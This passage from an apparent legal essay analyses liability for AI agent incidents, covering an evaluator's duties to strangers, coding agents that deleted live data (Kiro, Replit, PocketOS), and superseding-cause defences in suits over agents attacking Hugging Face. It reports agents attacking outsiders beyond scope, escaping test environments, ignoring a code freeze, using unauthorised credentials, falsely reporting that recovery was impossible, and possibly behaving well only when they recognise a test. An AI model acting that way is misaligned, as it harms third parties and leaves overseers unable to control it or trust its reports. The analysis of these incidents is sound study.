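The formula for the probability of necessity gives 0.86 if Sol replaces Mythos 5. In the simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Sol attempted an attack in 7 percent of runs and Mythos 5 in 60 percent, which gives a similar figure of 0.88. The agreement is partly luck, because two more bad runs by Sol in July would have lowered the first figure to 0.59. Even so, it is reasonable to conclude that Mythos 5's disposition made a large difference.

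All seven models had open internet access, so comparing them can show how the models differed but not how much the access mattered. Without internet access, no model could have reached the maintainer.

A model that never attacks may also be holding back for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the simulated challenges, but when it held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 with the same disposition might overcome the obstacles and attack.

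AISI also placed other models at the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test. Much of the difference between models may therefore be in whether they start an attack, since most of them often continued one that was already under way.

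In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more struck that agents from several developers chose unauthorised routes even though the developers had large financial incentives to prevent it. Mitchell's point is a good reason to think AISI should have expected trouble, but it does not explain why Mythos 5 caused so much more trouble than Sol when both were told to hack.

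Anthropic accepted a version of both views in August, when it attributed the Irregular and AISI incidents to two alignment problems and a failure of operational security. In a negligence claim against Anthropic, Sol's record would be useful evidence that a developer could already train a capable model to do this less often.

### What an evaluator owes to strangers

The maintainer of myNetwork never agreed to take part in a test. In English law, the natural starting point for a claim by someone in that position is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970). Three officers had taken a group of borstal trainees (young offenders in custody) to work on an island in Poole Harbour. The officers allegedly went to bed and left the trainees unsupervised. Seven trainees escaped at night, took a yacht, and damaged another moored nearby.

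The owners of the damaged yacht sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers. The House of Lords had to decide whether, assuming the allegations were true, the department could owe the owners a duty of care. People are not usually liable for failing to stop someone else from doing damage, but a majority held that a duty could exist here, largely because the officers had control over the trainees and an escape would obviously put nearby boats at risk. Whether the trainees' crimes should have ended the department's liability was a separate question about intervening acts.

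AISI's position is similar in several ways. It is also part of a government department, and it chose the agents, knew they were good at attacking computers, controlled their surroundings, and had nobody watching them as they worked. Its own later standard is stricter than negligence law. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI writes that evaluation environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

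In one respect, a victim of an agent has an easier case than the yacht's owners did. The trainees were people who made their own choices and could be sued themselves, so the claim against the Home Office was that it had failed to restrain them. An agent is not a legal person, and AISI started it, gave it a goal and connected it to the internet. A court could therefore treat the attack as harm that AISI caused by its own conduct, without relying on the special rule about control. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), where police officers knocked over a passer-by while arresting a suspected drug dealer, the Supreme Court confirmed that public bodies, like private people, are generally liable for harm they carelessly cause.

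The analogy is weaker on the question of who can sue. Lord Diplock, one of the judges in *Dorset Yacht*, limited the duty to people with property near the place of detention that escaping trainees were likely to steal or damage. On an island, that meant the owners of a few boats. Physical distance doesn't limit an agent with open internet access, and Mythos 5 chose a project that had no real link to its task. A court might accept a duty to anyone whose systems the agent could reach, which would be a very large group, or it might look for a narrower group, such as people whose names or software resemble something in the exercise. The narrower group would leave out many of the agent's possible victims.

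Diplock was also reluctant to let courts second-guess a department's choice between competing public interests. The Home Office ran relatively open borstals because it thought they helped young offenders reform, and it accepted some risk to the neighbours. AISI could similarly argue that realistic tests protect the public and that this justified the risk of allowing internet access. This argument defends the general policy better than the way it was carried out. Officers who go to bed when they should be on watch are not balancing public interests, and the same could be said of running an attacking agent for days without live monitoring.

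The biggest obstacle to a legal claim is the lack of damage. Demir and the maintainer mainly lost time, unlike the yacht's owners, whose boat was damaged. English courts rarely compensate even substantial financial loss unless it results from injury or property damage, or the defendant took on responsibility towards the claimant. If the malicious change had spread to the project's users and destroyed their files, the courts would also have had to decide whether lost data counts as property damage.

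A victim in the United States would probably have to sue in England. Foreign governments are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts, and the exception for torts is narrow. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. AISI's agents also acted from abroad, so the same reasoning could protect the British government.

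The standard of reasonable care for evaluators is becoming clearer. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and has since introduced tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. AISI resumed most of its work around the start of October. The Australian government has also published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*. Courts often use such documents as evidence of what a careful organisation would do, although they are not bound by them. An evaluator that repeated AISI's July set-up would therefore have much less excuse.

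### When an evaluator approves a model that later does harm

Evaluators can also contribute to harm without running the agent that causes it. Suppose an evaluator tests a model carelessly and reports that it is safe. The developer releases the model, and a customer's agent built on it wipes a stranger's server. The stranger might want to sue the evaluator as well as the developer and the customer.

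American law has a rule for this kind of case in section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another party that they should recognise as necessary to protect third persons or their property. If they perform it carelessly and a third person suffers physical harm as a result, they can be liable in any of three situations:

- their carelessness increased the risk of harm;
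- they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person;
- the harm happened because the other party or the third person relied on the service.

Courts have applied this reasoning to product testers. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let a claim go ahead against Underwriters' Laboratories, which had approved a fire extinguisher that later exploded.

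Reliance is the most promising of the three grounds for a claim against an AI evaluator. If an accurate report would have led the developer to hold the model back, a careless report helped to put it on the market. It is harder to show that the evaluator took over the developer's duty, since developers normally also do their own testing and make the final decision to release. The claimant would also have to prove that a careful test would have found the problem. The rule does not cover purely financial damage.

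An evaluator's responsibility depends largely on what it undertook to do. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, written before AISI's name changed, describes research that builds evidence about risks and informs policymaking. AISI does not license models or take responsibility for their release. A private company that sells a certificate of safety takes on much more responsibility. In the United States, a public evaluator would have a further defence. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) that the federal government was immune from claims over its certification of aircraft, because how thoroughly to inspect them was a policy choice that Congress had left to the regulator.

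The litigation over PIP breast implants shows how hard it can be to decide what a certifier should have noticed. PIP, a French manufacturer, secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received them. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system under European law. PIP usually knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone.

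One of the women, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the products or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a product might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Schmitt lost in the German courts, although Germany's highest civil court accepted in another case in 2020 that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients. In France, a Toulon court found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and the country's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. One argument against it was that it could have seen from PIP's purchase records that PIP had bought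 far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it made.

Like a company told of an inspection in advance, a model that recognises an alignment test may behave well for that reason, as the newer Claude models may have done. If courts followed the 2017 ruling, an evaluator would not have to assume that every model is hiding something. But transcripts in which a model wrote that it was probably in a test would be evidence like PIP's purchase records, and an evaluator that ignored them would have a weak defence.

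English courts have distinguished between physical injury and property damage when deciding whether an inspector owes a duty of care. In *The Nicholas H* (1995), a surveyor for a ship classification society let a damaged ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs, and it sank with its cargo. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty, partly because such societies work for the general good and might become defensive if cargo owners could sue them. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as airworthy did owe a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed. A careless AI evaluator would therefore be more exposed to liability if a model injured somebody than if it wiped a company's records.

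### Would liability deter independent testing?

The concern in *The Nicholas H* applies strongly to AI. An evaluator earns little from any single test, but a widely used model can do enormous harm. Most of the benefit of testing goes to the public, and UK AISI argued in 2024 that independent evaluations are critical to safe AI development. If evaluators were liable for all the harm their mistakes caused, some would leave the field. Others might run tamer tests that missed dangerous abilities, and developers would be left to judge their own models. Outside evaluators often have limited access and little time, so it would be unfair to treat their reports as guarantees.

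The Home Office made a similar argument in *Dorset Yacht*, warning that liability would make officers too cautious. Lord Reid disagreed, saying that public servants were "made of sterner stuff". Besides, the law should encourage caution when an evaluator is deciding whether to connect an attacking agent to the internet. AISI's changes suggest that an evaluator can contain its agents better and keep testing, although the riskiest work had to stop for about two months.

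Several people have proposed safe harbours, rules that protect someone from legal action if they meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. This would remove a deterrent to testing, but it would not affect claims by third parties. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy defines such research as work designed to avoid harm to the public, and a test with open internet access and no live monitoring would fit that definition poorly.

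SB 813, a California bill from 2025, proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. Certification would help those developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. That could give victims more reason to sue the evaluator that issued the certificate, because their claims against the developer would be weaker.

A safe harbour for evaluators should probably protect them from liability for wrong findings but not for failed containment. An honest evaluator can easily miss a dangerous tendency, especially in a model that recognises tests, and the fear of being sued over a mistake could discourage it from publishing its conclusions. Evaluators have much more control over whether an agent can reach people outside the test. If lawmakers want to protect evaluators whose containment fails despite proper precautions, they could require insurance or make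 the developer cover the victim's losses, since the developer usually benefits from the test and can better afford it.

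## Coding agents that damaged live systems: Amazon's Kiro and Replit

In the hacking tests, developers and evaluators controlled almost everything around the agent. In ordinary work, the customer usually decides what the agent can access and how closely to watch it. The company that sells the tool (the vendor) builds the harness, often around another company's model, and chooses its default settings. When the agent deletes something valuable, the vendor tends to blame the customer's settings, and the customer tends to blame the agent.

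Three questions help test those claims. The first is whether a careful person with the same permissions would have done the same thing. If not, the agent's own behaviour made a difference. The second is whether the agent could have done it with narrower permissions. If not, the permissions were a but-for cause. The third is who chose those permissions, or the defaults the customer left in place.

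### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to programmers and also uses itself. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

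Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The misconfigured control was a role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on. Amazon added that the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It denied that a second AWS outage had occurred, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

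Amazon both sold Kiro and used it, so it was responsible whether the cause was a flaw in Kiro or a mistake in one engineer's permissions. The distinction still matters commercially, because a flaw in Kiro would worry buyers more.

Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. An engineer with the same role would have had permission to delete the environment by hand, but that doesn't mean a careful engineer would have done it. Deleting and rebuilding is a normal way to repair a test system, but on a live one a careful engineer would first find out how long the rebuild would take. Gizmodo points out that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent did. Any comparison between Kiro and a careful engineer is tentative because Amazon has not published what Kiro was trying to fix or what it could see.

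Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion. Gizmodo reports that Kiro had the engineer's permissions and acted without the usual approval from two people. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems.

AWS told CRN that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). Kiro's documentation describes looser defaults, but it dates from 2026 and so cannot establish what the settings were in December 2025. Kiro's *Autopilot* page describes Autopilot, in which the agent edits files without asking, as the default mode and recommends Supervised mode for critical code. According to Kiro's *Privacy and security* page, commands need approval in both modes unless the user has marked them as trusted. Kiro checks only how a command begins, so trusting a harmless-looking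 opening can allow much more than the user intended.

The agent may also have access to AWS credentials stored on the user's machine, and neither mode changes what those credentials allow. An approval prompt can stop a command from running, but the role's permissions limit the damage if it does run. "User error" may therefore cover two separate choices, giving a role too much access and letting Kiro use it unsupervised. Amazon has not said whether the same person made both.

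### Replit's agent and the code freeze

Replit runs a platform where people build and host software by instructing an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it in a 12-day experiment, according to NDTV. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the production database. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a standing instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

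The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked, according to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY. The agent's claim also contradicted a description of the rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, that includes "any database changes". Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or did not know the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025). The false report did not contribute to the deletion, but it could have caused a separate loss if Lemkin had believed it and rebuilt the data from scratch.

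A careful person would not have deleted a live database during a freeze, so the evidence of misalignment is stronger here than in the Kiro case. The ignored instructions are better evidence than the agent's later statement that it had "panicked", which adds little because Anthropic's replays showed how misleading a model's account of its own conduct can be.

But the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still access the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". If the agent had only had access to a development copy, it could not have deleted the live data. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode that lets users work with the agent without risking live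 code. Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and, according to Tom's Hardware, promised to enforce code freezes.

Replit had chosen the original arrangement. Lemkin arguably made a mistake too, by relying on a written instruction to protect live data. His mistake seems smaller than Replit's, because a platform that sells programming by conversation encourages customers to expect the agent to follow plain instructions.

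### PocketOS and the token with too much access

A dispute from April 2026 involved more companies. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a credential mismatch in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The agent searched for a way to do this, found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the command. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

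Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An engineer in a hurry might have made the same guess, but using a token meant for another job was careless. Cursor's rules, as the agent quoted them, prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, so the rule did not strictly cover a command to Railway, although it was obviously meant to prevent this kind of damage.

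A token limited to web domains would have prevented the loss. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited this way and that all of them had full authority. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, some confined to one project or environment, but concedes that customers who took the easiest route got a token more powerful than they needed. A developer writing for The Daily WTF created a project token and was never offered a way to narrow it.

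These accounts are compatible if Railway let customers limit a token to one project or environment but not restrict what it could do there. A project token could then still have deleted the project's volumes, and PocketOS would have needed a token limited to the test environment to prevent that.

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but a deletion sent through its API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the same delay to API deletions and recovered all of PocketOS's data. Crane wrote before the recovery, when the newest usable backup was three months old and rental companies could not see the bookings of arriving customers.

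In the post, Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and leaves the question of the model's responsibility for later. Crane writes less about PocketOS's own failure to keep a recent copy of its data outside Railway. Leaving the token where the agent could read it was more excusable if Crane had no reason to know how much access it gave. The agent used access that nobody had meant to give it, so narrowing the permissions for its task would have done little while it could still read a more powerful token. Limiting an agent's permissions is therefore demanding, because it also means keeping stronger credentials where the agent can't get them.

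### Why "user error" and "AI error" can both be right

An accident can require both a person's action ("user error") and an agent's ("AI error"). Suppose, with invented figures, that Kiro would delete the environment in 20 of 100 attempts at the same repair and a careful engineer would do so in 2. By the formula for the probability of necessity, the probability that the agent's behaviour was necessary for the deletion is (0.20 − 0.02)/0.20, or 0.9. For the excessive permissions it is 1, because neither Kiro nor the engineer could have deleted the environment without them. Proving that the permissions were necessary therefore does not clear the agent.

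Amazon made a similar claim about a separate problem on its retail website in March 2026. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error with a cause "unrelated to AI", but accepted that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. If the engineer would not have made the change without the bad advice, the AI tool's mistake was a but-for cause, as were the outdated wiki and the engineer's decision to trust the advice. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document and found that Amazon had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting that discussed the outages. Amazon replied that no AI-written code was involved. That is consistent with the original wording, because an AI tool can assist a change without writing code.

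The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, makes the opposite simplification by attributing the Kiro outage to a malfunction of the tool.

Amazon, Replit and Railway all responded by changing access, review or recovery. These repairs were sensible, but they are poor evidence that the agents behaved acceptably. A company can add peer review much faster than anyone can retrain a model, and a hosting provider like Railway cannot retrain its customers' models.

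### When a foreseeable mistake becomes a design defect

A vendor can be at fault for a default setting that makes a customer's mistake likely or unnecessarily destructive. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Foreseeable risks include ordinary mistakes by users.

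In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), for example, an inexperienced operator was injured while using a high-lift loader on sloping ground. The manufacturer blamed the operator's lack of skill, and the operator blamed the design, which had no outriggers to steady the machine and no automatic lock on a lever. The California Supreme Court overturned a verdict for the manufacturer because the trial judge had told jurors to consider only the loader's intended use, when they should also have considered reasonably foreseeable uses.

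On this reasoning, Railway's instant deletion is the easiest of the defaults to criticise. The 48-hour delay on its dashboard shows that Railway had foreseen mistaken deletions and had a remedy. Railway could reply that automated programs relied on commands taking effect immediately, but most of them would presumably work just as well if Railway kept the data for two more days. Crane also complains that Railway's warning about backups was buried in its documentation, but even a prominent warning might not have been enough, because the *Restatement* generally prefers a reasonable safer design to a warning that leaves much of the risk in place.

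The case against Replit is also fairly strong, since separating development from production was standard practice in software long before AI agents. Replit could argue that the separation would have made its product harder for beginners, who are also the least able to set it up themselves. Kiro is harder to call defective. If it did ask for approval by default, the decisive choices were the role and the lack of supervision, which Amazon chose as an operator.

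Foreseeability also changes over time. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a group of agents. One agent that had no tool for deleting emails disabled its whole email client to protect a secret. Several reported finishing tasks when they had not. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default gives an agent on a personal computer access to all local files and credentials. After that study and the publicity about Replit, a vendor could hardly claim to be surprised by destructive shortcuts or false reports. The publicity also gave customers more reason to keep their own backups.

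Strict product liability is limited here because it mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. A claimant can make much the same argument in negligence by showing that a careful company would have chosen a safer default. The vendor may answer that the customer misused the tool, which raises the separate issue of superseding cause.

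### What contracts shift, and to whom

Vendors' terms usually place these losses on the customer. The AWS Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for configuring services properly and backing up their content. It also treats any action they permit a person or entity to take as their own. That wording does not clearly cover an AI agent, which is not a legal person. A policy covering AWS's AI services is more direct and makes customers and their end users responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of the services.

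Replit's terms go further. The August 2026 version, archived by ConductAtlas, excludes liability for any damages to the extent the law permits, and another archived clause puts use of the platform "entirely at your own risk". These terms came after Lemkin's loss, and commercial customers have a separate agreement. Replit's documentation makes Replit responsible for the agent's guardrails and users responsible for checking its inputs and outputs. A company can thus accept responsibility for guardrails while declining to pay if they fail. Masad's refund was voluntary, and a refund returns only the price of the tool, which may be far less than the value of the data.

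Such terms are reasonable to the extent that a vendor charging a small monthly fee doesn't know whether a customer's database is worth $100 or $10 million, and the customer can back it up. The argument is weaker when only the vendor controls the dangerous default, or when the customer could not have discovered it. Courts do not always enforce these terms. Many American states don't let a company exclude liability for gross negligence, and in England the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 generally requires exclusions of liability for negligent property damage or financial loss to be reasonable.

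The terms cannot take away the rights of an outsider who never agreed to them, and an injured outsider can sue for negligence without having a contract. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable to a driver hurt when a wheel collapsed, although the driver had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer.

The car rental companies had contracts with PocketOS, so its terms might limit their claims against it. Railway's terms with PocketOS could not limit their claims against Railway. But their loss was mainly disruption, so they would face the same reluctance from courts to compensate economic loss as the dental supplier. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller, and the US Supreme Court refused to compensate the charterers who had lost the use of the ship. A rental company that lost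 its bookings because an agent wiped PocketOS's database is in much the same position.

If an outsider does win damages from a vendor, the vendor's contract with its customer can still determine who ultimately pays. Under an indemnity clause, the customer promises to reimburse the vendor for claims arising from the customer's use of the tool. The outsider keeps the damages regardless of the clause, and the vendor bears the risk that a small customer cannot afford to reimburse it.

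## Would superseding cause protect the developer?

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm by its rogue systems. Hugging Face is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action (*Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, Bot Mutiny, 2026).

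A developer sued by a victim for damages could admit that it had been careless and still argue superseding cause, the defence that someone else's later act should end its liability. This defence is of little use to OpenAI, which ran its own test, and of more use to a developer that hired an outside evaluator.

### What the plaintiffs claim

LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. Only the owner or lessee of a hacked computer can sue under that law, so LASST relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets others challenge unlawful business practices. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property, and LASST cites as its loss the "dozens of hours" its staff took from other projects to brief regulators and others about the attack.

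The California Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy. Time spent on the lawsuit does not count. OpenAI can argue that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work, so the attack required no extra staff time.

LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST draws much of its account, including the warnings from May onwards, from the reports that OpenAI and METR published in August. It also objects that OpenAI disabled its cyber safeguards and gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST seeks an injunction and legal fees but no damages. OpenAI calls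 the suit "completely without merit".

Two more suits followed in the same court. On November 12, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their counsel included lawyers from LASST. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and know that the systems don't consistently act as intended.

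On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable", and a plaintiff must establish foreseeability to defeat most arguments about superseding cause. Bonta also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew or should have known about before July could have put it on notice.

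OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California's suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because it is hard to call an agent's attack on a stranger unforeseeable if every major lab has identified the problem.

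### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Hacking laws target people who break into computers on purpose. The main US federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access without authorisation, and California's statute requires that the defendant acted knowingly. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised.

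In the Hugging Face attack, the clearest evidence of knowledge comes from the agents, which wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope. The rule that a company knows what its employees learn at work does not obviously extend to AI agents. LASST therefore has to prove what people at OpenAI knew, and they did not realise their agents were inside Hugging Face until after the attack ended.

Wilful blindness might substitute for actual knowledge, but the test is demanding. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's staff investigated the warnings and repaired the flaws they found. Restarting the tests two days after shutting down Artifactory may have been careless, but it doesn't look like an attempt to avoid learning something. A California court could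 read the state's statute more broadly.

The injunction LASST wants has the same weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, including through its agents, and after the next incident OpenAI could reply that it had not known. LASST also argues that making outsiders bear the cost of unsafe development is an unfair business practice. This argument avoids the weakness because a practice can be unfair without being a crime.

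For a victim who wants compensation, that leaves negligence as the main route, with superseding cause as one of the developer's possible defences.

### When a later act ends liability

American courts took much of their law on intervening acts from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). Section 442 lists considerations, such as whether the later act was extraordinary and whether it produced a different kind of harm from the one the defendant had risked, and other sections deal with particular situations.

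Under Section 448, a deliberate wrong or crime is a superseding cause if the defendant's carelessness merely gave someone the opportunity to commit it, unless the defendant should have realised that someone was likely to take that opportunity. Section 449 adds that another person's act, whether innocent, careless or criminal, cannot excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the defendant negligent. For example, a burglary does not excuse a security company that forgot to lock the warehouse.

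Under Section 452, someone else's failure to prevent harm threatened by the defendant's conduct normally does not excuse the defendant. It does if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted entirely to that person, because of the passage of time or for some other reason.

The best-known application of the rule in section 449 is *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), from New York's highest court. Felix was digging up a street to install a gas main. Derdiarian, who worked for a subcontractor, was sealing the pipe beside a kettle of liquid enamel heated to 400°F. A driver who had failed to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove through the site's single wooden barricade. The car hit Derdiarian and the kettle, and the enamel set him on fire, but he survived.

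Felix argued that the driver was to blame. The court disagreed, because a proper barrier is meant to protect workers from cars that leave the road. It held that a later act cannot supersede the defendant's negligence when the risk of that act is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent". Felix only had to foresee the general kind of accident, not the seizure or the flying enamel, which nobody could have predicted.

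The same court had reached the opposite result two years earlier in *Ventricelli v. Kinney System Rent A Car* (1978). Kinney had rented out a car with a boot lid that would not stay shut. The customer was standing behind the parked car, trying to close the lid, when another car lurched forward and hit him. Kinney's carelessness was a but-for cause, since the customer would not otherwise have been standing there. But a faulty lid is dangerous mainly because it may fly up while someone is driving, and the customer was hurt in a different way.

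The *Restatement (Third)* drops most of these separate rules. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful, and section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act also contributed. Under this approach, calling an act a "superseding cause" just means concluding that the harm fell outside those risks.

California still uses the older term, "superseding cause". Under the Judicial Council's jury instruction on third-party conduct, CACI No. 432, a defendant who raises this defence must prove all four of its elements: the other person's misconduct came after the defendant's own conduct, it was a highly unusual response to the situation, the defendant had no reason to expect it, and the resulting harm differed in kind from what the defendant's conduct could have been expected to cause.

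### The model's own decision

A developer might argue that the agent made its own choice. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and hundreds of them joined in despite recognising that it was off limits. If human contractors had done this, section 448 would at least let OpenAI argue that their actions were a superseding cause.

Section 448 is hard to apply here because it is about third persons, and the model is something the developer made and, in this case, started. Courts can treat animals and natural forces as intervening causes, so the model would not need to be a legal person, but a developer would struggle to present the operation of its own software as an outside force. California has also barred the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

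Even if a court treated the model like a person, section 449 would probably defeat the defence. In the California case *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a contractor left a bulldozer unlocked overnight. Some drunken young men started it, couldn't stop it, and jumped off. It travelled about a mile, damaging property and injuring people. The state supreme court held that the contractor could be liable even though the men had acted deliberately, because a bulldozer out of control is so dangerous that its owner should guard against meddlers. With an attacking agent, the developer or evaluator starts it, so no meddler is needed.

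*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) is a closer analogy for the developer's training. A Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced each other along the freeway to get there first, and one of them forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station blamed the teenagers, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because reckless driving was the danger that a race for money created. A developer creates a comparable danger if it rewards a model for getting results without making sure that it got them properly. The analogy is imperfect because a developer has good reasons to train for persistence, while the station had no similar need to make its listeners race.

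The defence gets stronger the further the harm is from anything the developer should have worried about. The advocacy groups' complaint mentions an Anthropic model that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Suppose the only carelessness a claimant could prove was weak containment in a hacking test, and the agent used its internet access to send the police a false tip about a murder. The developer could argue that containment exists to prevent break-ins, so the false tip was a different kind of harm. The claimant would reply that containment exists to keep the agent from affecting outsiders at all. The outcome would probably depend on how broadly the court described the risk, and neither *Restatement* gives a formula for deciding how broad that description should be.

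### The evaluator's misconfiguration

In the Irregular cases, the developers can point to a human organisation's mistake, but an act counts as intervening only if it comes after the defendant's conduct. Claude broke out of one of Irregular's environments in January, and other models were still getting out of them in the spring. If a network was already open when a developer sent its model in, the opening was an existing condition of that test. The developer could call it an intervening act only in relation to conduct that came before the opening, such as training the model or agreeing to remove the safeguards.

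The table applies the considerations in section 442 to a case where a developer agreed to remove its safeguards and an evaluator then carelessly left the network open. This assumes a court accepts that the evaluator's mistake came after the developer's agreement.

| Consideration in section 442 | The open network |
|---|---|
| Was the harm different in kind from what the defendant had risked? | No. A break-in is what safeguards help to prevent |
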